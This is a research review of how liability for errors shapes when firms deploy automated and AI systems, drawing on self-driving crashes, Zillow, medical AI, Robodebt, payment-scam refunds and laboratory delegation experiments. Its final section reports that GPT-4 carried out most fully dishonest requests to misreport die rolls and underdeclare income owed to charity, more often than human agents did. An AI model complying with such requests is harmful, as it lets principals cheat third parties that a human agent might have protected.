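The jury put two thirds of the blame on a driver who, according to Electrek, thought Autopilot would prevent a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that in many automated systems, a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

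In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

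Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided that the company had no criminal liability. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez did neglect the road, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly, watching a machine that was nearly always right.

Adding a supervisor can reduce what a firm pays for harm by much more than it reduces the harm itself. Suppose an unsupervised system causes $10 of harm per use and the firm pays all of it. A supervisor who catches half the errors cuts the harm to $5. If courts then put two thirds of the blame on the supervisor, the firm pays only $1.67, five sixths less than before. If the supervisor costs $6 per use, the firm still saves $2.33, although society is spending $6 to prevent $5 of harm.

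An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so this works best when the supervisor is a customer, like McGee, or an independent professional.

Automation bias makes supervisors less useful than they appear. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), student volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while volunteers without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

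Professionals can also be misled by wrong suggestions from AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. If a hospital relied on its senior radiologists to catch the system's errors, they would therefore miss about half of them, at least on mammograms like these.

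In a follow-up, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that volunteers were less prone to automation bias if they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. This finding is the best argument for leaving some liability with the supervisor, but it assumes that the supervisor has the time and information to override the machine, which a driver with two seconds to react may not have.

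Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After they had become used to AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall, and the study carries a correction.

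Bauer also models how much of the work people must do actively to keep their skill constant. The minimum share is

*h = γ/(φπ + γ)*

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* is how fast failures rebuild it. If *φ* and *γ* are equal, people must stay actively engaged in 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails in 10 per cent of them, and in 99 per cent of cases when it fails in 1 per cent. The reason is that failures are the only events people learn from in this model. Training on invented failures, as pilots do in simulators, would relax the result. Without something of the kind, a more reliable system leaves its supervisor less able to deal with the failures that remain, while the supervisor's legal responsibility stays the same.

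Google avoided this problem by giving up a supervised product. Around 2013 it let employees test a system that drove on motorways while they were supposed to watch the road. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the idea because drivers lost track of what was happening and couldn't take over safely. Google could have launched the system two years before Autopilot, and drivers would have taken most of the blame for crashes. It chose a slower route on which it would pay for crashes itself, which is direct evidence against ORDER as a rule for every company.

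### House prices as an opinion and as an offer

Zillow, an American property website, has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value, since 2006. In recent years the median error has been about 2 per cent for homes on the market, where the model can use the asking price, and about 7 per cent for other homes. On a $400,000 home, 7 per cent is $28,000. An owner who trusts a low estimate may sell too cheaply, and Zillow doesn't make up the difference. In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by homeowners who said that low estimates had made their homes harder to sell, partly because the court considered the estimates to be opinions.

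In April 2018, 12 years after the first Zestimate, Zillow began buying homes itself, using algorithms to help set the price. Zillow bore the loss whenever this business, Zillow Offers, paid too much. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and wrote down the value of its housing inventory by $304 million. In November it announced that it would close the business, which lost about $881 million that year, but it still publishes the Zestimate.

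The order fits the hypothesis, and so does how quickly Zillow stopped once the losses were its own. But buying a house is a harder problem than valuing one, even with the same algorithm. Suppose the estimates are 7 per cent too high for half of all $400,000 homes and 7 per cent too low for the other half. The errors average zero across all readers. But if Zillow offers to buy at those prices, owners will accept only the high offers, and it will overpay by $28,000 on every home it buys. This problem was milder in practice, because Zillow charged fees and some owners accept less for a quick sale, but it doesn't arise at all when people only read the estimates. Zillow also had to predict what each home would sell for several months later.

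Opendoor's history also weakens the case for ORDER. The company has bought homes at prices set by algorithms since 2014, before Zillow tried it, and stayed in the business after losing about $1.4 billion in 2022. Companies will evidently risk large losses of their own if they expect enough profit.

The Zestimate is not much help to CARE either. Zillow owed nothing for the estimates' errors, but in 2019 it paid a $1 million prize to a team that had improved on its model's accuracy by about 13 per cent. Zillow does pay for some of the errors through lost advertising revenue, because visitors who stop believing the estimates may stop visiting.

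### Medical advice and medical decisions

Most medical AI advises a doctor. By July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. A doctor who follows a bad suggestion usually remains liable for the patient's treatment. A few systems make the diagnosis themselves. The first was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and no specialist has to look at them. Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed.

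The advisory systems had a 20-year head start. The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and by 2012 radiologists used such software on most American mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 626,000 mammograms and found no benefit from the software. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with it and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The software's developers bore little of the cost of its errors, but it probably spread mainly because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for its use.

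Differences in payment also complicate comparisons among newer systems. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) counted about 67,000 claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for software that helps doctors assess heart disease, and 15,000 for autonomous eye screening. Medicare paid roughly $1,000 for the heart analysis and less than $50 for the eye examination, a gap that could explain the difference in claims even if liability had no effect.

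The ORDER hypothesis also predicts that developers who want to avoid paying for errors will build advisory tools, while clinics with the same aim will prefer the autonomous eye examination, because its developer has promised to pay for its errors. If clinics' own liability were the main obstacle, autonomous screening should have spread quickly, but it hasn't. This is mild evidence against the hypothesis, though the developers' behaviour supports it.

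Technical difficulty and regulation are strong alternative explanations for which systems were deployed first. An advisory tool can be useful with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a system working alone. Most advisory tools reached the market by showing that they resembled a device already on sale, whereas IDx-DR had to pass a trial with 900 patients. It found 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others.

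Accepting liability can also be a way to sell a system. In Bauer's model, clients can't tell from AI-assisted work whether the provider could catch the AI's mistakes, because all the work looks good. A promise to pay for failures costs a capable provider less than an incapable one, so clients can treat the promise as evidence of capability. Digital Diagnostics may have accepted liability because its system was reliable enough to keep the expected payments low. If so, the company bears a high share of the error cost because its system is good, and comparing that system with a weaker one would wrongly suggest that liability made it better.

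In January 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the start-up Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Politico reported that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the system, so an injured patient could sue an insured company. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs.

A second pilot, for new acne prescriptions, began in October. Nolla Health's system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and could be blamed for a bad one. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews decisions only afterwards, which makes the company the more obvious defendant.

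Both pilots started with decisions that rarely do great harm. This fits the condition *b > sE*, since a company that pays for all its errors will prefer decisions with a small error cost. Limits on what the systems could do, or cautious regulation, would explain the pattern equally well.

### Robodebt

In 2016 the Australian government automated part of its search for people it had overpaid in benefits. Officials had long compared the income that claimants reported with tax records and investigated the differences, if necessary by asking employers. The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from the tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt unless the person could prove it wrong.

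Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and had no income except benefits for the other half earned an average of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the system will calculate that the person was overpaid by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person will be asked to repay A$2,275 that they don't owe.

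At first the government gained money from the errors, because it collected on false debts. The claimants lost that money and had to search for payslips up to several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The losses began to shift to the government in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bear those costs, while the ministers and officials who designed the scheme personally paid very little.

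Robodebt is the best evidence for the hypothesis among these cases, because technical difficulty can't explain its deployment. Anyone could have divided annual income by 26 fortnights decades earlier, and the result was less accurate than the investigation it replaced. Checking was feasible, since payslips could settle most disputes, but the government left that work to the claimants. The law wasn't permissive either, as government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. Access to tax data helped, but officials already had those data under the old process.

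The case has limits because a government isn't a profit-seeking firm, and this one had promised voters that it would save money. The system also did simple arithmetic, far from modern AI. Michigan made a comparable mistake with software that accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated accusations and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In both places the accused had little money and few lawyers, so the government could expect to pay little for its errors.

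### Automated trading

Firms automated trading early, even though they had to pay for the errors. A group at Morgan Stanley was using computers to trade the bank's own money in the mid-1980s, and by 2009 high-frequency traders accounted for more than half of American share trading. Robo-advisers, which automatically invest customers' savings, reached the public only around 2010, and their customers bear the losses from poor investment choices. The system whose errors fell on its owner came first by more than 20 years, whereas ORDER predicts the opposite sequence.

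A system's errors can cost its owner enormous sums. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but forgot the eighth, where orders set off old, unused code. In 45 minutes the firm made more than 4 million unintended trades and lost over $460 million. Outside investors rescued it within days, and it later merged with a competitor.

Trading firms accepted this risk because computers are much faster than people and can profit from very small price differences. Market data are plentiful, and a firm can measure its gains and losses within seconds. Capability, data and quick checking predict early adoption, and here they outweighed the firm's high share of the cost of errors. Robo-advice was not viable until customers were willing to manage their savings online, so the 20-year gap doesn't measure the effect of liability alone.

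Trading firms don't bear all the losses either. On 6 May 2010, automated selling contributed to a "flash crash" in which American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, and investors who sold at the bottom lost money through no fault of their own. A trader who earns bonuses in good years and doesn't repay them in bad ones also bears less of the losses than the firm's owners do. But neither point supports ORDER much, because Knight's owners did bear losses, and other trading firms kept using algorithms after seeing them.

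## What happened when the law moved losses onto firms

Comparing a product before and after a law changes who pays for its mistakes can show the effect of liability more clearly than comparing two similar systems, because the product stays the same. Few such changes have concerned AI directly, so the best evidence comes from bank payments and medical implants.

### Cash machines in two countries

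In the 1980s and early 1990s, some bank customers said they hadn't made cash withdrawals that appeared on their statements. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. The rule followed *Judd v. Citibank*, in which a judge refused to accept that the bank's systems were infallible, because no customer could have proved otherwise. British banks told these customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

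In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that this policy left British banks ignorant of their own mistakes. Branch staff sent complainants away, so the banks had no central records in which to look for patterns. Dishonest employees knew the bank was unlikely to catch them. They tended to use cash machines near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless.

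The error rates that British officials and banks admitted to rose quickly once customers sued. In June 1992 the minister responsible for banks said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day, or 1 in 1.5 million. As hundreds of customers sued in the High Court, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000 and finally 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. At a billion transactions a year, the minister's figure implies fewer than 700 errors, the last official figure about 29,000 and Anderson's 100,000. The machines can't have become 44 times less reliable in a few months, so the early figures were low mainly because hardly anyone had looked for errors.

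Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* reports that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though the American banks paid for the fraud. British banks protected customers' PINs with secure hardware, while most American banks relied on ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware as evidence to use against customers who complained. For American banks, the hardware's only benefit was preventing fraud, and most didn't think that was worth the price. American banks installed cameras to settle disputes in places with more crime, such as New York and Los Angeles.

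Security spending is a poor measure of how careful a firm is, because one that doesn't pay for its errors may still spend heavily to prove it made none. In one British case, a police constable complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, and the bank had the constable prosecuted for attempted deception. It emerged at the trial that the bank had investigated none of another 150 to 200 disputed transactions.

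False refund claims cost the average bank in the United States about $15,000 a year, although British bankers warned that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of them.

A comparison of two countries is still weak evidence. Anderson gives no American error rate, so we don't know whether the refund rule led to fewer errors. The United States had thousands of small banks, different courts and different patterns of crime, any of which could explain why its banks bought less hardware. Anderson was also a paid expert for the customers suing the British banks. Comparing American banks before and after the *Judd* ruling would have been more convincing.

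### Britain's refund rule for payment scams

Three decades later, Britain introduced its own refund rule for a different kind of loss. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as their bank or selling goods that don't exist. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019, but customers of other firms usually got little back.

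Since 7 October 2024, the firm that sends the payment has had to refund most scam victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that receives the payment covers half. If someone sends £10,000 to a scammer's account, each firm now loses £5,000, whereas the receiving firm would usually have lost nothing before. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

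Banks use automated systems to flag payments that look suspicious. The rule makes firms pay for many of the scams these systems miss, but customers still bear most of the harm when the systems stop genuine payments.

The fullest study of the rule is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned. The evaluators collected data from 23 firms that together handle 95 per cent of payments over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. They also interviewed 25 firms and other organisations. To estimate the change in scam losses, they used this regression:

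*Y = α + β₁T + β₂P + seasonal terms + ε*

*Y* is the value of scam payments made in a month. *T* equals 1 from January to September 2024, when firms knew the rule was coming and may have been preparing for it, and *P* equals 1 from October 2024. *β₂* is therefore the difference between the first year of the rule and April to December 2023. The seasonal terms allow for a peak in scams every summer. The evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months, because otherwise the latest months would have looked better than they were.

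Losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month (*β₂* = −£6.1 million), which is 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The estimated fall was £7.0 million a month if the preparation period started three months earlier and £5.5 million if it started three months later. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing scams, handling claims and reporting data. Subtracting these costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The cost estimate is rough because, when firms couldn't say how much of their spending was due to the rule, the evaluators assumed it was between 50 and 80 per cent.

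Refunds cost the industry about the same as before. Firms refunded 65 per cent of losses, up from 54 per cent, but there were fewer losses to refund.

### Which firms improved

Firms in the voluntary code were already refunding most of their customers' losses, so their share of the cost of errors rose much less than other firms' did. This difference allows a rough comparison.

| | Firms in the voluntary code | Other firms |
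|---|---|---|
| Losses refunded before the rule | 64% | 16% |
| Losses refunded after the rule | 73% | 35% |
| Significant increases in anti-scam activity, average per firm | About 7 | About 8 |
| Firms that introduced or changed payment delays | 2 of 11 | 6 of 12 |

The number of significant increases was almost the same in both groups, which suggests that the change in refunds to firms' own customers was not the main influence. But the rule also made both groups liable for scam payments they received. Frontier Economics reports that firms in the code linked the rule most clearly to their work on incoming payments, where their liability was new. One said that without the rule it would not have been making major changes to how it detects the accounts scammers use to collect money, because it was busy with another large project.

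The firms with the worst records improved most. Among the five that had been receiving the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five receiving the least, it fell by at most 23 per cent, and at some it didn't fall at all. The evaluators take this as evidence that the rule worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose from it. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a firm hit by an unusually large wave of scams in 2023 would probably have had a lower rate in 2025 under any rule.

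The interviews give more direct evidence of why firms acted. One firm outside the code expected the rule to raise its annual losses from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm called the threat of these losses "the main driver behind the investment". Its actual losses were about half the forecast.

### What the firms bought

Of the 23 firms, 20 said they had increased their own monitoring of outgoing payments since 2023, and 12 had used tools from outside suppliers. Some of these tools look for signs that a scammer is directing the customer, such as unusual behaviour on a phone or computer.

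Machine learning was part of this investment. Various firms told Frontier Economics that they had expanded their use of it to detect fraud, and some had begun using it to screen people opening accounts. The firm whose chief executive led the review bought new machine-learning models and a system for holding suspicious payments. A bank signed up to the voluntary code already used 33 AI fraud-detection models to select payments for its staff to discuss with customers.

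Staff remained important because many victims refuse to believe a warning, and some calls to persuade them last for hours. One large bank spent £3.6 million on a 42 per cent increase in its capacity to prevent these scams, and by 2025 it was detecting 53 per cent of attempted scams by value. Other controls were simple, such as a notice in one bank's app that shows whether the bank is really calling. The bank introduced new detection rules at the same time, and reports of criminals impersonating it then fell by more than 70 per cent.

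These examples support CARE, since firms that had to pay for more of the losses put more effort into preventing them. But the examples are firms' own accounts of their successes, and many of the firms said they would have made some of the investments anyway.

### Doubts about the fall in losses

The evaluation has no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. In the same month, more firms had to start checking whether the name a customer enters matches the account, and firms gained the right to hold suspicious payments for longer. Either measure could have reduced scams regardless of who pays for them. But scams might have increased without the rule, since people are making more payments online and criminals have better AI tools. In that case, the rule prevented more than £73 million of losses.

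The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, says the £73 million fall was "due to the policy". Its evaluators say only that the rule was at least partly responsible. The regulator reports no evidence of firms leaving the market, but the evaluators mention one small company, Tred, that closed in early 2025 and blamed the rule.

The rule doesn't cover unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, so losses from that fraud can serve as a crude comparison. They barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025, so a general decline in fraud is less likely to explain the fall in scam losses. But the comparison is poor if criminals move from one kind of fraud to another.

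Some criminals probably did move to other types of payment. Losses on scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the regulator had finalised the rule, and many firms already include these payments in their scam figures. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase in scam payments abroad, and if scams that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as the others, the rule's estimated net result is close to break-even, between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

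Losses on comparable payments rose by 20 per cent, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. This seems to contradict the fall, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluators count it when the victim makes the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to realise what has happened, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for older scams.

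The evaluators also sorted their data by the date of the claim. Excluding investment scams, claims in the second half of 2025 were 20 per cent higher than two years earlier in their data and 21 per cent higher in UK Finance's. The two datasets agree, but this doesn't independently confirm that scams fell. Late reporting also doesn't explain the whole difference. If scams had been steady before October 2024 and then fallen, late reporting would have delayed the fall in claims, but it wouldn't have made them rise. For claims to rise, scams must have been growing earlier or victims must have become more likely to claim. Repeating the study in 2027 would give more reliable results, because most of the late reports will have arrived by then.

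### The cost to customers of stopping genuine payments

A bank that pays for missed scams can reduce its losses by stopping more payments, including genuine ones. About 90 in every million transfers are scams. If a system catches half of the scams and wrongly stops one genuine payment in a thousand, it stops about 22 genuine payments for every scam it prevents.

Suppose a bank could catch ten more scams of £750 each by flagging another 10,000 payments. It would save its half of the refunds, £3,750, and spend perhaps £2,000 on checking the alerts, so it would gain £1,750. If each delay takes £3 worth of a genuine customer's time, customers would lose about £30,000 worth of time to prevent £7,500 of scams. The bank would go ahead unless it expected annoyed customers to leave. Laws that penalise platforms for illegal content can similarly encourage them to remove too much.

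British banks stopped more payments. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried about holding up a company's payroll. A consumer organisation described a customer with very limited mobility who depended on online banking and suffered when her account was frozen.

Firms did not provide comparable figures on held payments or false alarms, so how often they delayed genuine payments is unknown. Some said they concentrated on risky payments, and one said its systems were stopping fewer genuine payments as they improved. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks, reported few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments transfers grew by 12 per cent in the rule's first year. The harm was therefore probably not large enough to stop many people using Faster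 Payments. But the estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million leaves out the cost of delays, and even a modest cost per customer could cancel it out.

Firms can also return losses to customers by refusing claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception. Firms outside the voluntary code applied the deduction of up to £100 in 93 per cent of cases, and firms in the code did so in 53 per cent. After the rule took effect, refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because firms keep records differently and their customers fall for different scams. A law can therefore raise the firm's share of losses without fixing what that share will be.

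As in the dispute over cash machines, some bankers expected refunds to make customers careless or dishonest. The evaluators found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims, by value, as false. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the increase occurred only at larger firms outside the voluntary code.

### Medical implants

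Payments kept growing under the British rule, but liability can also stop people making useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines American suppliers of polymers, the plastics and similar materials used in medical implants. These suppliers suddenly, and largely unexpectedly, faced a higher risk of being sued over implants that other companies had made.

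The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if patents fell from 100 to 80 in the affected field and rose from 100 to 110 in the other, the estimated effect would be a fall of 30. This is a stronger design than the British evaluation's, because events that affect both fields cancel out. It still depends on the assumption that the two fields would otherwise have changed in the same way.

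Galasso and Luo found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. Gans puts the fall in implant patents at 35 per cent and attributes it to a possible extension of liability law, while Galasso and Luo attribute it more specifically to a rise in the polymer suppliers' risk. The difference matters because innovation fell among implant makers, not among the suppliers whose risk had risen.

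A supplier with many other customers may stop selling to implant makers. Suppose it earns $10,000 a year from one of them and expects $50,000 a year in legal costs. It will withdraw even if patients would have gained $1 million from the implant, because it receives almost none of that benefit. An AI developer might likewise refuse to supply its model for medical use if it earned small fees from a medical start-up but had to pay when the start-up's product injured someone.

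The result shows that making firms bear a larger share of the losses can lead them to develop less of a product. It doesn't show whether the earlier amount was too high or too low, because patents measure inventions, not patients' health, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

Lawsuits can also discourage product launches without slowing invention. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device makers. Firms became less likely to introduce new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, even if nobody had sued them. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow. If AI companies behaved similarly, a wave of lawsuits over medical chatbots might delay launches without stopping the research behind them.

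### Liability when AI prevents the loss

The hypothesis usually concerns AI whose mistakes create a new loss, such as a false search summary. But when a fraud detector misses a scam, criminals steal money they would have stolen without it, so the bank is worse off only by what it paid for the detector.

Greater liability for customers' losses makes a scam detector more attractive to a bank. Suppose a detector costs £50,000 a year and prevents £100,000 of scams. A bank that refunds 20 per cent of its customers' losses would save only £20,000, so it wouldn't buy the detector. At 60 per cent, it would save £60,000 and buy it. The same change in the law could make a bank withdraw a chatbot that gives customers bad financial advice. These two effects could offset each other, so a study that measured only liability's effect on total AI use might find no effect.

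The British rule appears to have increased demand for AI that prevents losses. The founder of a fraud technology company told Frontier Economics that firms' liability for scams appeared explicitly in presentations to investors. Since August 2023, 86 companies have applied to test fraud-related technology in the financial regulator's "sandbox" for new products, making up 46 per cent of all applicants. But banks had already planned many of their investments, so the rule may have brought some purchases forward more than it created new ones.

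None of these studies can test ORDER properly, because they don't record which of several AI systems a firm launched first. The timing among British banks does fit the detector example. Banks in the voluntary code had been refunding most losses, and they often had well-developed monitoring before the rule. Smaller firms outside the code described building completely new systems. But the banks that joined the code were also larger on average and may have cared more about fraud from the start.

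The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive could provide a better test from 9 December 2026, because it covers physical injuries but not purely financial losses. Researchers could compare how quickly companies launch medical and financial AI systems in Europe before and after that date, using launches in the United States to account for improvements in the technology. If ORDER is right, medical launches in Europe should slow relative to the others, except for systems that mainly prevent injuries.

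## Laboratory experiments on handing decisions to machines

Even when a firm would pay the same for an error made by a person or a machine, the people who work there may prefer to let a machine decide, because they expect to feel less guilt or receive less blame if someone else gets hurt. The pattern the hypothesis predicts would then have a psychological cause as well as a financial one. The most direct test would compare how willing people are to let a machine decide when they risk their own money and when they risk a stranger's. Most experiments so far instead compare handing a decision to a machine with handing it to another person.

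### Less blame after a failure

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 participants at a German university in 2019. Participants had five minutes to solve ten puzzles by choosing the pattern that completed each sequence. They then chose whether a stranger's pay would depend on their own answers or on those of a delegate. For half the participants, the delegate was another participant. For the other half, it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to do as well as the people in the room. A computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and the stranger earned extra money if it was correct.

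The answer itself didn't affect the decision-maker's pay, but the stranger could raise or cut that pay by up to €4. The stranger set the amount in advance for each possible case, such as a failure after delegation.

Of the participants who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person. With about 75 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The true effect on delegation could be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 26. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles themselves.

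Strangers were more lenient about the algorithm's mistakes. After a failure, they gave an average reward of €0.85 to people who had used their own wrong answer and €1.30 to people who had used the algorithm's. When the delegate was a person, the corresponding rewards were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants don't seem to have foreseen the leniency toward the algorithm, and delegation did not measurably rise.

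Even the fall in blame is uncertain. Feier and colleagues tested each gap in rewards separately, but the finding depends on whether the gap was larger for the algorithm than for the person. Judging from their published figures, a difference between the two gaps as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Reluctance to use machines, and its reversal

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that people hesitated to delegate tasks to a machine when the tasks affected third parties. Impartial observers were also fairly critical of people who delegated them. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern.

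Gogoll and Uhl used a purely mathematical task, at which people hardly expect a machine to fail, while Feier and colleagues chose visual puzzles so that a failure would seem plausible. Participants therefore had more reason to trust the machine in the earlier experiment, which makes their reluctance to use it more puzzling. The judges also differed. Someone who has just lost money through a machine's mistake may put it down to bad luck, while an impartial observer may think it careless to have used the machine at all.

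*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with 5,639 participants, in which people were more willing to delegate a decision to an AI system than to another person. Participants chose between two donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could delegate the choice, and their own pay didn't depend on it. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI system and 7 per cent when it was another participant. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent.

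The second experiment also varied whether anyone would be affected:

| Delegate | Donation might be paid | Donation was hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 29.7% delegated | 25.9% delegated |
| Another person | 15.9% delegated | 20.7% delegated |

When the choice had real consequences for others, people were slightly more willing to delegate it to AI and less willing to delegate it to a person. This result is the best evidence for a psychological cause in these experiments. Participants also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real and the available delegate was AI, which Hüholt and Szech interpret as people finding reasons to hand over responsibility.

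Other results fit that interpretation less well. When participants had to choose which donation to destroy, a more unpleasant decision, they delegated to AI no more often. Of those who delegated to AI in the first experiment, 44 per cent said it would make a better decision, which is the capability explanation, and only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, though people may be unwilling to admit to that motive. The experiment never put participants' own money at stake, so it can't show whether they would have delegated less if they had borne the result themselves.

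In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept. Participants who shared the decision with a machine felt as responsible and as guilty as those who shared it with a person.

### Cheating without asking for it

Being able to delegate to a machine may affect what people ask it to do more than whether they use it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2025), which led the research.

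In the basic task, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes got 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it:

| How participants reported | Stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
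| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when the instructions were vaguer, presumably because they never had to state the lie explicitly. Köbis and colleagues then let participants choose whether to use the machine, expecting vaguer controls to attract more users. About half of the participants delegated regardless of the controls.

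These results support CARE more than ORDER. A manager who tells a sales system to maximise revenue resembles the participant with the dial, and can benefit from misleading claims without asking for them. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. The agents they picked were less honest than the agents on offer, which is a small example of a selection effect.

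The researchers' budget bore the cost of cheating on the die rolls. In another experiment, cheating hurt a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross, to which participants owed 35 per cent of the earnings they declared. Those who wrote instructions for an AI model wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, and those who wrote for a person wanted 85.0 per cent. In the die-roll task, written instructions to machines and to people did not differ significantly. The interface therefore seems to matter much more than whether the agent is a machine.

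Human agents often refused to cheat. They carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and 26 per cent in the tax task, even though refusing cost them a bonus. GPT-4 carried out 93 and 61 per cent. Replacing an employee with software can therefore remove someone who would have protected outsiders by refusing to cheat. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty.

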